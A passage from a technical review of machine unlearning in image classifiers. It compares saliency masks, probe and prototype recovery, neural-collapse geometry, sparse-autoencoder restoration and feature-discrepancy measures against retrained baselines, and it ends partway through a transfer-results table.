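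Low overlap could mean that each class depends on different weights, or just that the gradients are noisy. Noise is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the overlap was 0.674 for masks computed from the same images with scrambled labels, and 0.83 between the Fisher and saliency masks for the same class. The selection evidently depends on the images. The finding that mask choice hardly matters does not require all classes to share a mask, because a random mask gave the same result.

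### Unlearning with the late layers frozen

To test the concentration account directly, Habbati and colleagues froze the fourth block and the output layer and trained only the earlier layers, which contain 24.8% of the weights. Forget accuracy still fell to between 0% and 4% in all 60 runs, although training took somewhat longer. The table compares what probes and prototypes recovered.

| Model | Probe, CIFAR-10 | Probe, CIFAR-100 | Prototype, CIFAR-10 | Prototype, CIFAR-100 |
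|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late layers frozen | 96.8% | 92.2% | 92.1% | 59.0% |
| Saliency mask | 98.0% | 92.5% | 93.2% | 25.5% |
| Retrained | 91.8% | 87.4% | 41.5% | 25.5% |

This weakens the gradient-concentration explanation. If masks gave equal results because they all acted on the late layers, freezing those layers should have changed the results. Yet forget accuracy stayed near zero, and the probe results on both data sets and the prototype results on CIFAR-10 passed the equivalence test against the saliency mask. The earlier equivalence was also well established on these measures.

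Prototype recovery on CIFAR-100 is the exception. It was 67.9% in the original models and stayed at 59.0% with the late layers frozen, but fell to 25.5% with the saliency mask. The difference of more than 30 points between the two methods is too large to be noise, even on this unstable measure. Tripling the learning rate did not reduce the difference, so insufficient training is an unlikely cause. However, the methods also trained different numbers of weights, which could account for part of the difference.

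Habbati and colleagues accept that the experiment refutes part of their account, since forgetting in the outputs does not require changes to the late layers. They keep the narrower claim that changing those layers moves the prototypes towards their positions in a retrained model. The forgotten class still remains separable. On CIFAR-100, an auditor who relied on prototype recovery would conclude that SalUn matched retraining exactly, even though the probe's accuracy on the forgotten class was five points higher than after retraining.

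A simpler explanation for the results with both random masks and frozen layers is that the unlearning loss depends only on the outputs, so training almost any sufficiently large set of weights can reduce it without breaking up the class in the hidden layers. Habbati and colleagues similarly conclude that removing a class from the hidden layers requires a different objective, not a better mask.

### Utility, softer masks and image generators

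Masks could still help limit damage to retained data, which the equivalence tests did not cover. *Exploring Nonlinear Pathway in Parameter Space for Machine Unlearning* (2025) tested a mask that selects 10% of a network's parameters on the task of forgetting a random 10% of CIFAR-10. It reports that this mask preserved the model's utility better than a random mask of the same size. The mask also made training epochs about 75% faster on average, because it selects or freezes parameters in whole groups, and the gradients of frozen groups can be skipped.

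SalUn may select weights that matter as much to the retain set as to the forget set. Citalamangalam Kumaran and colleagues therefore compute two scores for each weight by multiplying its value by its gradient, once on the forget set and once on the retain set. They rank weights by the difference or ratio of the two scores. A weight with a forget score of 0.8 and a retain score of 0.7 would rank below one with scores of 0.4 and 0.1. Their method selects groups of weights that make up 30% of the network, resets them to random values and retrains them on the retain set.

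To measure the damage, they matched each forgotten image with the retained image of the same class that the original model represented most similarly. This gave 4,575 images that careless unlearning should harm most. Across eleven settings, they report that their method damaged these images less than selecting weights by forget score alone. This result concerns utility, so it is compatible with Habbati and colleagues' finding about recoverability. In a preliminary test with one class and one seed, Habbati and colleagues found that subtracting the retain gradient from the forget gradient hardly made the mask more specific to the class.

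Researchers disagree about whether to update the weights to which the loss is least or most sensitive. *Sharpness-Aware Parameter Selection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) recommends updating those along which the training loss is flattest. It argues that these weights are the hardest to move during unlearning, because small changes to them barely affect the loss. The Fisher mask does nearly the opposite, because it selects weights with a large average squared gradient, which usually indicates a steeply curved loss.

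A mask does not have to be all or nothing. Fan and colleagues tried a soft version, which leaves every weight trainable but adds a penalty proportional to $\lVert\theta-\theta_o\rVert_1$, the sum of all absolute changes to the weights. It did worse than the binary mask, with an average gap of 2.19 instead of 1.15 when the model had to forget 10% of CIFAR-10, and 4.30 instead of 2.65 for 50%. Tran and Le (2025), in *WSS-CL*, multiply each weight's gradient by a number between 0 and 1:

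$$s_i=\left|\,2\left(\frac{1}{1+e^{-g_i}}-\frac12\right)\right|,$$

where $g_i$ is the forget-loss gradient at that weight. Their method first makes the model's predictions on the forget set uniform, then pushes the activations of forget and retain images apart. They tested it without a mask, with a binary mask and with the soft mask, for 10% and 50% of the training images on both CIFAR data sets.

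The soft mask had the smallest average gap in all four settings, but its lead over the next best version ranged from 0.01 to 1.20 points. The binary mask was worse than no mask in three of the four. For small gradients, $s_i$ is roughly $|g_i|/2$, so a weight with a gradient of 0.01 receives about 0.5% of its normal update. The soft mask thus changes the size of the training steps as well as their distribution over the weights, and either could explain the improvement. Tran and Le also report an average gap of 2.20 for SalUn when forgetting 10% of CIFAR-10, nearly twice the original figure. This discrepancy exceeds most of the differences between their three versions. All of these gaps are measured on outputs, so they cannot be used to tell whether a soft mask removes more from the hidden layers.

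The case for saliency masks may be stronger in image generation, which Habbati and colleagues did not study. Fan and colleagues removed the class "aeroplane" from a diffusion model, which generates images by gradually removing noise. With a random mask, the model produced noisy images for "aeroplane" and worse images for several other classes. The saliency mask avoided both problems, but the evidence consists of sample images for one forgotten class. Later work has continued to use selective updates. *Sculpting Memory* (2025) combines a dynamic mask with a new loss to remove several concepts from diffusion models, and *PECKER* (2026) criticises earlier methods for spreading their updates too widely.

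The matched comparison also does not cover other architectures or the removal of individual examples. Vision transformers and language models may distribute their gradients differently, and locating knowledge in language models is a separate research problem. Testing the removal of randomly chosen examples would be especially informative, because Fan and colleagues reported a larger improvement for these than for whole classes. Such examples come from every class, so prototype recovery would not apply and researchers would have to look for traces of individual images.

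## What an unlearned image classifier still encodes

Image classifiers are convenient for studying what knowledge survives unlearning, because researchers have labelled images of the forgotten class and can test whether the hidden layers still distinguish them from other images. Most studies examine the features, which are the activations of the last hidden layer. In a well-trained classifier, the features have a simple geometry, which helps explain how a model can stop predicting a class and still encode it.

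### Neural collapse

Papyan, Han and Donoho described this geometry in 2020 and named it neural collapse. It appears late in training, once the network makes almost no errors on its training images. Let $\mu_k$ be the average feature vector of class $k$, measured from the average over all classes, and let $w_k$ be the output layer's weights for that class. The features of each class gather tightly around $\mu_k$. The class means spread out until every pair forms the same angle, the widest that all pairs can have at once, with

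$$\cos(\mu_i,\mu_j)=-\frac{1}{K-1}$$

for $K$ classes. Each $w_k$ comes to point in the same direction as $\mu_k$, and the output layer in effect assigns every image to the class with the nearest mean.

With three classes, the feature means lie 120 degrees apart. To stop such a network from predicting "cat", an update can break up the group of cat features, or leave the group intact and turn $w_{\text{cat}}$ away from it. Either change can bring forget accuracy to zero.

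### Probe accuracy after unlearning

Gao and colleagues tested which of the two happens. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and ResNet-50 networks on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, and applied seven unlearning methods. Three of these were random labels, SalUn and gradient difference. A fourth, SCRUB, trains a copy of the model to match the original's outputs on the retain set and diverge from them on the forget set. UNSIR trains on artificial noise that maximises the loss for the forgotten class, then trains on retained images to repair the damage. SVD projection, the method of *Deep Unlearning*, removes directions in activation space that distinguish the forgotten class, without training. The seventh method, plain fine-tuning on the retain set, left forget accuracy at 48% on CIFAR-10, so the table omits it.

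For each model, Gao and colleagues trained a linear probe on the full data set, including the forgotten classes with their true labels. The table gives the probe's accuracy on test images of those classes.

| Model | CIFAR-10, 1 class | CIFAR-100, 1 class | Tiny-ImageNet, 20 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 75.0% | 66.1% |
| Retrained | 77.4% | 85.2% | 30.4% |
| SalUn | 92.6% | 77.8% | 56.5% |
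| Random labels | 92.5% | 79.0% | 57.8% |
| UNSIR | 85.3% | 73.6% | 61.1% |
| SCRUB | 74.8% | 72.4% | 56.9% |
| Gradient difference | 67.1% | 67.2% | 54.7% |
| SVD projection | 61.8% | 67.0% | 63.6% |

In the two single-class settings, the unlearned models themselves recognised less than 4% of these images. On Tiny-ImageNet they recognised less than 10% with every method except SVD projection, where the model still recognised 59% and had hardly forgotten the classes. Gao and colleagues conclude that many methods only appear to work and that a simple probe recovers nearly the original accuracy.

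### The retrained baseline

The main objection to this conclusion comes from the second row of the table, where a probe recognised 77% of the images from a CIFAR-10 class that the retrained network had never seen. The probe could do this because general features learned from the other nine classes also help to separate the tenth. Probe accuracy is therefore evidence of suppression only to the extent that it exceeds the retrained model's.

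The results by this measure are mixed. On CIFAR-10, SalUn, random labels and UNSIR exceeded the baseline by 8 to 15 points, while the other three methods fell below it. On CIFAR-100, no method exceeded it. The clearest evidence of suppression comes from Tiny-ImageNet with 20 forgotten classes, where every method scored at least 24 points above retraining.

Oddly, the retrained model on CIFAR-100 did better than the original, which had trained on the forgotten class. This is possibly because the accuracy counts only how many forgotten images get the right label, so a probe that assigns the label too freely scores well. The probe's accuracy on retained classes was about two points below the retrained model's own accuracy, which fits this explanation. Results vary widely between the five classes tested, with standard deviations of 6 to 16 points for most models, so small differences in this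 column mean little.

Gao and colleagues apply the retrained control and discuss the objection, attributing the retrained model's result to the transferability of learned features. But they do not subtract that result. They treat low probe accuracy as a goal in itself and look for methods that push it lower than retraining does. This goal makes sense for a developer who wants the concept gone, but it is stricter than deletion as defined by retraining.

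Researchers cannot use another study's baseline either. Yong, Ong and Chan (2026), in *Erased, but Not Gone*, also removed one class from a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, and their probe on the retrained model recognised only 45.1% of that class's images. Habbati and colleagues found 91.8% with the same architecture and data set. The networks had different training schedules, and Yong and colleagues trained their probe for ten epochs at a low learning rate, which may be too little to learn a loosely grouped class. A probe accuracy of 75% on an unlearned model would suggest strong suppression against the 91.8% baseline and none against the 45.1% baseline.

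In Yong and colleagues' experiment, SCRUB scored 46.0%, almost the same as retraining, which is consistent with its CIFAR-10 result in the table above. Amnesiac unlearning scored 74.7%, and a method that shrinks the weights most important to the forget set scored 70.2%, both far above retraining. UNSIR scored 54.2%, fairly close to retraining, but the probe then recognised only 23.9% of the retained images. UNSIR's low score reflects general damage to the features, so a probe test should always report results for the retained classes too.

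Pretraining can make the test almost uninformative. When Gao and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment with vision transformers pretrained on ImageNet, the probe recognised 98.2% of the forgotten class in the original model and 97.7% in the retrained one. A method that removed nothing from the features would therefore exceed the retrained baseline by only half a percentage point.

*Do Vision Models Truly Forget?* (2026), which studies models that several parties train jointly on different parts of each record, counts only probe accuracy above the retrained baseline as residual class information. In *Source-Free Class Relearning*, Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri (2026) point out that a probe trained on labelled cats may be learning about cats from those labels. Their test therefore trains on random vectors in feature space instead of images. They run these vectors through the output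 layer and keep its labels for the ones it classifies most confidently. They assign the label "cat" to the least confident ones, which tend to lie near the boundaries between classes. They then retrain the output layer on these vectors and check whether it recognises real cats.

Across three data sets and three architectures, much of the information that several unlearning methods were meant to remove could be recovered in this way. But only some of these methods left more recoverable information than a matched retrained model did. A test without labelled images therefore still needs the retrained model as a baseline, because general features can also support recovery from random vectors.

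### A misaligned output layer

Neural collapse also allows a more specific diagnosis. Gao and colleagues measured how far the output weights for a class had turned away from its features:

$$\left\lVert \frac{w_k}{\lVert w_k\rVert}-\frac{\mu_k}{\lVert \mu_k\rVert}\right\rVert,$$

which is 0 when the two point the same way and 2 when they are opposed. After unlearning, this distance stayed small for the retained classes and grew considerably for the forgotten one. With random labels, forget accuracy fell to nearly zero within the first few training steps, while probe accuracy hardly changed from beginning to end.

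They also prove that under neural collapse a change to the output layer is enough. If the features stay fixed and the developer applies gradient ascent to class $k$, with ordinary training on the other classes and a penalty on large weights, the optimal weights are

$$w_k=-(1-\gamma)\,\mu_k,\qquad w_i\propto\alpha\mu_i+\beta\mu_k\quad(i\neq k),$$

with $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. The forgotten class's weights point directly away from its own features, and every other class's weights tilt slightly towards them.

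Suppose the classes are cats, dogs and lorries, their means have length 1, and $1-\gamma=0.5$, $\alpha=0.9$ and $\beta=0.3$. A typical cat photograph now scores −0.5 for "cat" and −0.15 for both "dog" and "lorry", so the model never chooses "cat". A typical dog still scores 0.75 for "dog", 0.25 for "cat" and −0.6 for "lorry". The model has completely forgotten "cat" and still recognises the retained classes, with all its features unchanged.

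The proof assumes fixed features, so it cannot show that real methods leave them unchanged. Nearest-mean accuracy, which ignores the output layer, is a better guide. On CIFAR-10, it was 94% for the forgotten class in the original models and 47% in the retrained ones. It was still 94% after SalUn and 80% after random labelling, so these methods left the class well grouped. Gao and colleagues used random labels, which makes it less likely that Habbati and colleagues' similar prototype results are an artefact of their own way of assigning labels. Gradient difference reduced nearest-mean accuracy to 52%, close to retraining. Misalignment therefore explains the results of some methods well, but those of others only partly.

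Misalignment between a class's weights and its features doesn't by itself prove suppression either. A network retrained without cat images has only learned that "cat" is a wrong answer, so nothing in its training aligns its "cat" weights with the features of cats.

### Tying the output layer to the features

Gao and colleagues' remedy, class-mean-features (CMF) unlearning, prevents the output layer from turning away from the forgotten class's features. At the start of each epoch, the developer computes the mean features of every class, including the forgotten one, centres and normalises them, and uses them as the output weights. These weights stay frozen while the rest of the network trains on an existing unlearning loss. If the cat features stay together, the recomputed "cat" weights will point at them again the next epoch, so the loss can stay low only if the features themselves change.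 The table gives results for one forgotten class on CIFAR-10.

| Method | Forget accuracy with CMF | Probe with CMF | Probe without CMF |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNSIR | 12.9% | 31.2% | 85.3% |
| SCRUB | 33.8% | 60.7% | 74.8% |
| Gradient difference | 54.5% | 68.0% | 67.1% |
| SalUn | 78.1% | 84.7% | 92.6% |
| Random labels | 80.7% | 85.7% | 92.5% |

Gao and colleagues report that CMF methods consistently bring probe accuracy well below the retrained model's, but only UNSIR does so in all six of their settings. On CIFAR-10, probe accuracy remained above the retrained model's 77.4% for SalUn and random labels, and CMF did not improve gradient difference. Accuracy on the retained classes stayed between 91.8% and 94.3%, compared with 94.7% after retraining.

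The drawback is poor forgetting at the output. With CMF, random labelling produced a model that still correctly classified four out of five images of the forgotten class. This suggests that ordinary random labelling had relied on the output layer to forget, and had little effect when it could not do so. The results for UNSIR are much better, but they cover only the last hidden layer, and Gao and colleagues leave deeper layers for future work.

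Le, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *POUR*, draw a different method from the same geometry. They project every feature vector onto the space perpendicular to the forgotten class's weights $w_u$:

$$z'=\left(I-\frac{w_uw_u^\top}{\lVert w_u\rVert^2}\right)z.$$

Under neural collapse, the remaining class means keep equal angles to one another after this projection, so the retained classes stay as well separated as possible. A second version trains the earlier layers to produce the projected features directly. Le and colleagues prove that the projection is optimal for the retained classes under their assumptions. But Yong and colleagues could still identify 83.4% of the forgotten class by probing the features after the plain projection, and 70.2% after the trained version, compared with 45.1% after retraining.

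The geometry suggests why a linear probe can still identify the forgotten class. Features that point exactly along $w_u$ end up at the origin, where every retained class gets the same score. The forgotten class has lost its direction, but its images' features still sit at one point, away from all the other class means. A probe with a constant term can pick out that point by giving the forgotten class a small fixed score that the other classes exceed only near their own means.

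### Restoring features with sparse autoencoders

Probes read the features without changing them. Jang and colleagues instead edited the activations inside an unlearned model to see whether the forgotten class would return. They used sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite an activation vector $h$ as a combination of a few items from a large dictionary:

$$z=\mathrm{TopK}(W_e h+b_e),\qquad h\approx W_d z+b_d.$$

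The list $z$ is longer than $h$, but TopK sets all but its $K$ largest entries to zero. Because so few entries can be active at once, individual entries often represent recognisable things, such as a beak or a wheel. Researchers also call these entries features, in a narrower sense than above.

Jang and colleagues used vision transformers pretrained on ImageNet-21K and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 or ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The classes to forget were birds in CIFAR-10 and petrol pumps in ImageNette. For each dictionary feature, they computed precision (how often an activation of the feature came from the class) and recall (how often the class activated it), then combined the two into an F1 score. They kept the 20 highest-scoring features for birds and the top 40 for petrol pumps. These features were highly specific to their class, since removing them from the original model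 lowered accuracy on that class by 83 to 99 points, depending on the layer, and changed accuracy on other classes by less than one point.

To test restoration, they passed the same image through the original and the unlearned model and changed each selected feature $j$ to

$$\hat z_j=z_j^{\text{unl}}+\alpha\left(z_j^{\text{orig}}-z_j^{\text{unl}}\right),\qquad \alpha=10.$$

They decoded the result, ran it through the unlearned model's remaining layers, and counted the return of the forgotten class as a sign of suppression. The table shows accuracy on the forgotten class after restoration for seven of the eleven approximate methods and for retraining. L1-sparse fine-tunes on the retain set with a penalty on large weights, Bad-T makes the model imitate an untrained network on the forget set, and EU-K resets the last few layers and retrains them on the retain set.

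| Model | Birds, layer 8 | Birds, layer 10 | Petrol pumps, layer 8 | Petrol pumps, layer 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 95.7% | 99.4% | 43.4% | 99.0% |
| Random labels | 100% | 100% | 4.3% | 99.8% |
| SCRUB | 100% | 100% | 0.3% | 95.9% |
| L1-sparse | 97.6% | 99.4% | 84.7% | 96.9% |
| SalUn | 63.3% | 96.3% | 33.2% | 100% |
| UNSIR | 38.5% | 86.7% | 20.8% | 82.3% |
| Bad-T | 0.5% | 0.0% | 2.9% | 1.2% |
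| EU-K | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Jang and colleagues conclude that most methods only suppress the class. By their stricter definition of deletion, retraining from the pretrained checkpoint, which they included as a control, also only suppresses it. On CIFAR-10, the class was at most about four points easier to restore with any method than with this control. The only large excess over the control in the table is 41 points, for L1-sparse on petrol pumps at layer 8.

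The retrained result also raises doubts about the test. That model's output layer had never trained on an image labelled "bird", yet the model answered "bird" for nearly every steered image. Pretrained features may explain part of this, but the steering is also extreme. If a feature has the value 2 in the original model and 0.5 in the unlearned one, the formula sets it to 15.5. Such values could make "bird" the top answer merely by lowering the scores of all the other classes. Steering the same number of unrelated features by the same factor would help check this, as would setting $\alpha=1$, which copies the original values exactly.

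Low restoration is just as hard to interpret. If an unlearned model's features are identical to the original's, the difference in the formula is zero and steering changes nothing. The cat classifier whose output constant was set to −100 would therefore score 0% and be counted as deletion, although its hidden layers are unchanged. EU-K, which Jang and colleagues present as effective deletion, may score zero for the same reason, since it leaves the layers before the reset ones unchanged.

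### Networks with readable weights

In networks of this size, nobody can look at the weights and see whether "bird" is still there. Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, therefore studied networks small enough for direct inspection. Each has two layers and learns to evaluate a logical formula such as

$$(x_1\wedge x_2\wedge x_3\wedge x_4)\vee(x_5\wedge x_6\wedge x_7\wedge x_8),$$

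which is true if all the variables in at least one bracket are true. Every bracket, or clause, plays the part of a concept. After training, some neurons in the first layer have large positive weights on exactly the variables of a clause and so detect it. Others have a negative effect on the output and cancel false alarms. Combinatorial interpretability is the practice of reading the clauses off these patterns.

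Kodama and colleagues made such networks forget one or two clauses while still recognising the rest. They used cosine distance, which is 0 for the same pattern and 1 for unrelated ones, to compare each clause's weights before and after unlearning. In the detecting neurons, the distance was 0.000 after gradient ascent and 0.004 after subtracting a task vector. The networks no longer responded to the clause, but its pattern was still clearly present in the weights. Cosine distance ignores a uniform shrinking of the weights, but plots also show that the weights stayed close to the original.

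A third method, distillation, trains a new network from random weights to imitate the old one on data without the forgotten clause. Its cosine distance was 1.013, so nothing of the old pattern remained. Kodama and colleagues included no ordinary retrained model. This student network is the nearest substitute, although the old network's outputs could pass on traces of the clause.

The surviving patterns affected how easily the networks relearned the forgotten clause. Training on that clause alone restored recognition after a median of 7 epochs in networks unlearned with gradient ascent, 10 with task vectors and 17 with distillation. Training only on other clauses restored it within 60 epochs in 46% of the gradient-ascent runs and 83% of the task-vector runs, but in none of the distillation runs.

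Kodama and colleagues argue that this recovery retraces the erasure. For each clause and neuron, they split the weight change during recovery into a part parallel to the change during erasure and a part perpendicular to it. After task-vector erasure, the parallel part averaged 91% to 100% of the length of the whole change. Random changes would give about 30% to 40% for clauses of four to eight variables. This is stronger evidence against random drift than for a reversal, because the variables within a clause are interchangeable, so any training would probably raise or lower their weights together and produce a high figure. The measure also doesn't distinguish weights that moved back towards the original from weights that moved further away.

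These networks show, more directly than any probe of a large classifier can, that an update can suppress a concept completely while leaving its encoding almost intact. They can't show how often this happens in other networks. Unlike "cat", a clause has exact boundaries and a known set of inputs, and a neuron in an image classifier often responds to several unrelated things. Kodama and colleagues leave application to larger models for future work.

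## Comparing an unlearned model's features with a retrained model's

Probes and restoration tests check for traces of the forgotten class, but they can't show whether the unlearned model otherwise resembles one that never trained on the forget set. Dolgova and colleagues study whether an unlearned model has the features that retraining would have produced, including any that the original model lacked. They call this wider question feature recovery. They argue that a mismatch matters even when the outputs agree, because the two models may respond differently to further training.

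### Why equal outputs can diverge

Suppose a developer trains only the output layer, or prediction head, and freezes the rest of the network. Let $\phi(x)$ be the features of input $x$ and $W$ the head's weights, so the output is $f(x)=W^\top\phi(x)$. One gradient step of size $\eta$ on an example $x_i$ changes the weights to $W-\eta\,\phi(x_i)g_i^\top$, where $g_i$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the output. The output on any input $x_j$ becomes

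$$f^+(x_j)=f(x_j)-\eta\,g_i\,\phi(x_i)^\top\phi(x_j).$$

Write $k(x_i,x_j)$ for the product $\phi(x_i)^\top\phi(x_j)$ in a given model. If a retrained and an unlearned model have equal outputs, they share $f(x_j)$ and $g_i$. Their new outputs therefore differ by

$$\eta\,\big(k_{\text{unl}}(x_i,x_j)-k_{\text{retr}}(x_i,x_j)\big)\,g_i.$$

Suppose the retrained model has features 1 and −1 for two inputs and a head weight of 1, while the unlearned model has features 2 and −2 and a head weight of 0.5. Both models output 1 and −1. Each head weight is then updated with one gradient step on the first input, using a learning rate of 0.1 and an output gradient of 1. The retrained model's weight and its output on that input both fall to 0.9. The unlearned model's weight falls by twice as much, to 0.3, because its feature is twice as large, and its output falls to 0.6.

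The head-update proposition adds up these gaps over all inputs. Let $\Phi$ be the table of features, one row per input, and let $F^+_i$ list a model's outputs on all inputs after a step on $x_i$. Then

$$\sum_i\frac{\lVert F^+_{\text{retr},i}-F^+_{\text{unl},i}\rVert^2}{\eta^2\lVert g_i\rVert^2}=\left\lVert\Phi_{\text{retr}}\Phi_{\text{retr}}^\top-\Phi_{\text{unl}}\Phi_{\text{unl}}^\top\right\rVert^2,$$

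where the norms sum the squares of all entries. In the example, each of the four entries on the right differs by 3, so both sides equal 36. Equal outputs survive every possible single step only if the two tables of products are identical.

The gap also depends on $g_i$. It is close to zero for an example that both models already classify correctly with high confidence, and large when someone trains on forget examples with their true labels. The proposition covers only a single step, and longer training can close some gaps. In the example, the unlearned model learns faster, but its head can express the same functions as the retrained model's, so both would normally reach the same outputs eventually. A model with no feature that separates roses from tulips can't reach those outputs, because training the head can't add that feature.

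### A deletion that creates a new feature

Dolgova and colleagues construct a small example in which retraining without the forget set adds to what a model learns as well as removing from it. Each input consists of a shortcut $s$ and a pair of numbers $\tilde z_1,\tilde z_2$, and each label $y$ is 1 or −1. The shortcut always equals $cy$, for a constant $c$, so it predicts the label perfectly. The pair carries an XOR signal, which depends on whether the two numbers have the same sign. Equal signs mean $y=1$ in the retain set and $y=-1$ in the forget set, which makes up a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the data.

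The numbers in the pair have size $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ in the retain set and $\sqrt{1-\varepsilon}$ in the forget set. If $\varepsilon$ is 1%, the product $y\tilde z_1\tilde z_2$ is 0.01 for 99% of the data and −0.99 for the other 1%, which averages to exactly zero. The network is

$$f(s,\tilde z)=as+\tfrac12(u^\top\tilde z)^2-\tfrac12(v^\top\tilde z)^2,$$

where $a$ is the weight on the shortcut and the difference of squares can represent the XOR. Training starts with $a=0$ and $u=v$, so the squares cancel. On the full data, they go on cancelling and only $a$ grows.

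After the 1% is deleted, the XOR agrees with the label on every remaining example. During retraining, the XOR's contribution and the shortcut's weight both keep growing, but the XOR's contribution grows roughly exponentially with the shortcut's weight, so the shortcut's share of the total feature strength tends to zero. The retrained model has learned a feature that the original model lacked entirely.

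The proof works for arbitrarily small deletions, but only because the forget examples are unusual. When $\varepsilon$ is 1%, their XOR inputs are about ten times as large as those of the retain set, and the cancellation is exact by design. The proof shows that unlearning can require new features, but not how often it does.

Random labelling does not reproduce the change. Since nobody can predict a random label, the best output on a forget example is zero. The shortcut and the XOR point in opposite directions on these examples, so the network builds up just enough of the XOR to offset the shortcut. The ratio of shortcut strength to XOR strength tends to

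$$\frac{1-\varepsilon}{2\varepsilon},$$

which is 49.5 for a 1% deletion, compared with zero for retraining. Adding ordinary training on the retain set leaves this limit unchanged.

Gradient ascent eventually reaches the same ratio as the retrained network, but it takes almost as long as retraining if the initial weights are small enough or the shortcut is strong enough. After long training, the original model classifies the forget examples very confidently, so the gradient that should undo this starts out tiny. Time in this theorem corresponds to the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps, so raising the learning rate might reduce the number of steps needed.

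The retrained network becomes confidently wrong on the forget examples because the XOR predicts the opposite label there, whereas random labelling leaves the output near zero. Comparing outputs on the forget set would reveal this difference, so the construction is not an example of different features producing matching outputs.

### Similarity to retrained models

Earlier comparisons with retraining mostly relied on CKA. In *Are We Truly Forgetting?*, Kim, Cha and Kim (2025) removed 100 random classes from a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-1K. Every unlearned model was more similar to the original model than to the retrained one, and the methods ranked differently by CKA than by accuracy.

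A single retrained model is an unreliable reference, because retraining with another seed gives different features. *AI Engram* (2026) therefore also computes CKA between retrained models with different seeds and finds that it is below 1. Yong and colleagues trained ten reference models for their CIFAR-10 experiment. On images of the forgotten class, CKA between pairs of these models ranged from about 0.78 to 0.84. An eleventh retrained model averaged 0.80 against the ten, the original model 0.58 and the two versions of POUR 0.63. SCRUB scored 0.52 and amnesiac unlearning 0.09, so both were less similar to the retrained models than the original model was.

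The mismatch extended to retained classes. Yong and colleagues compared the average shift in activations that unlearning causes with the shift that retraining causes. For SCRUB, the two shifts had a cosine similarity of 0.93 on the forgotten class but −0.28 on the retained ones. For the eleventh retrained model, the similarity was 0.96 on the forgotten class and 0.54 on the retained ones.

*Benchmarking Unlearning for Vision Transformers* (2026) makes similar measurements and also finds that unlearned models are not necessarily closer to the retrained model than the original is. It draws a different conclusion, that successful unlearning need not reproduce the retrained model's internal representations. This is reasonable if success means correct outputs right after unlearning. If someone will train the model again, the head-update proposition gives a reason to require more than correct outputs.

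A low CKA score also does not show whether the unlearned model is missing some of the retrained model's features or has extra ones.

### Separating missing features from extra ones

To tell these apart, Dolgova and colleagues use a definition of features from *On the Joint Interaction of Models, Data, and Features* (Jiang, Baek and Kolter, 2023). It uses the principal components of the last hidden layer's activations on a common set of images, which are the directions along which the activations vary most. Each component has a response pattern, which is its value on every image, and a strength, which is the amount of variation it accounts for. Components in two models count as the same feature if their response patterns correlate strongly, even if the components involve different neurons.

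Many features defined this way appear in only some models. Jiang and colleagues trained 20 ResNet-18 networks on random subsets of CIFAR-10 and took 50 components from each. Matching these 1,000 components left 680 distinct features. Features present in more images tended to appear in more of the models. This suggests one way deleting data could change what a network learns.

Dolgova and colleagues therefore compare groups of models. In a reference group $\mathcal R$, they cluster matching components into features, each with an average response pattern $c_t$ and an average strength $w_t$. For each feature, they find the highest absolute correlation $\rho_t$ between $c_t$ and any leading component of any model in the other group, $\mathcal M$. The penalty for a poor match is

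$$d_t=\sqrt{1-\min\left(1,\rho_t/\gamma\right)^2},$$

where $\gamma$ is the correlation at which a match counts as complete. The directional discrepancy is the average penalty, weighted towards strong features:

$$D(\mathcal R,\mathcal M)=\sqrt{\frac{\sum_t w_t^2d_t^2}{\sum_t w_t^2}}.$$

The discrepancy is 0 if every reference feature has a good match and 1 if none has any match. Suppose the retrained models have two features, with strengths 4 and 3. If the unlearned models match the first completely and the second at 60% of the threshold, the penalties are 0 and 0.8, and the discrepancy is $2.4/5=0.48$.

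With the retrained models as the reference, $D(\mathcal R,\mathcal M)$ measures missing features, and swapping the groups measures extra ones. The two-sided discrepancy combines both:

$$D_{\leftrightarrow}(\mathcal R,\mathcal M)=\sqrt{D(\mathcal R,\mathcal M)^2+\frac{\lVert w_{\mathcal M}\rVert^2}{\lVert w_{\mathcal R}\rVert^2}D(\mathcal M,\mathcal R)^2}.$$

This measure is lenient in two ways. It counts a feature as recovered if even one model in the group has it, and it doesn't penalize a matched feature for having the wrong strength. The two models in the earlier numerical example would have a discrepancy of 0 and a CKA of 1, although one training step makes their outputs diverge. Dolgova and colleagues separately checked the original models' ten strongest features and found that several methods had changed those features' strengths substantially, sometimes much more on forget images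 than on test images.

### Eight methods on CIFAR-100

The main experiment uses ViT-Tiny, a small vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21K and fine-tuned on CIFAR-100. The forget set contains one class from each of the 20 superclasses, which together make up 20% of the training images. Each group consists of 20 models with different seeds, and the results are averaged over three such forget sets.

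Five of the eight methods are fine-tuning on the retain set, random labels, SalUn, AMUN (which uses adversarial examples) and NegGrad+ (a form of gradient difference). Influence unlearning (IU) estimates how the weights would have differed without the forget set. Representation Unlearning (ReprUnl) changes the features directly. The eighth, LTD, is by two of the same researchers.

Some features disappeared after retraining and others emerged, and the two groups contributed about equally to the discrepancy. This is the best evidence that the lesson of the XOR example applies to real networks, although a feature counts as new here if none of the 20 original models has a close match for it.

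On forget images, some unlearned models' features stayed near the original model's and others moved far from them, but none came close to the retrained model's. ReprUnl had the smallest average gap from the retrained model in ordinary accuracy, about one percentage point, but the largest two-sided discrepancy on the forget set. With NegGrad+, most of the mismatch came from missing features, which suggests it suppressed too much.

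Dolgova and colleagues found similar patterns with a ResNet-56, including when they deleted only 4.64% of the training images. The deleted images showed fish and aquatic mammals with blue borders, or trees and flowers with green borders, so the deletion targeted a colour shortcut. On SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, most methods left the model close to the original.

### Transfer to flower photographs

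To test whether missing features matter in later use, Dolgova and colleagues froze each network and trained a new head to classify the flower species in Flowers-102. The table gives each network's directional discrepancy from the retrained model, measured on the flower photographs, the accuracy of the new head, and the forget accuracy on CIFAR-100 with the original head.

| Model | Missing-feature discrepancy | Flowers-102 accuracy | CIFAR-100 forget accuracy |
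|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 0.000 | 90.29% | 0.0% |
| Original | 0.049 | 89.71% | about 100% |
| IU | 0.050 | 89.69% | 100.0% |
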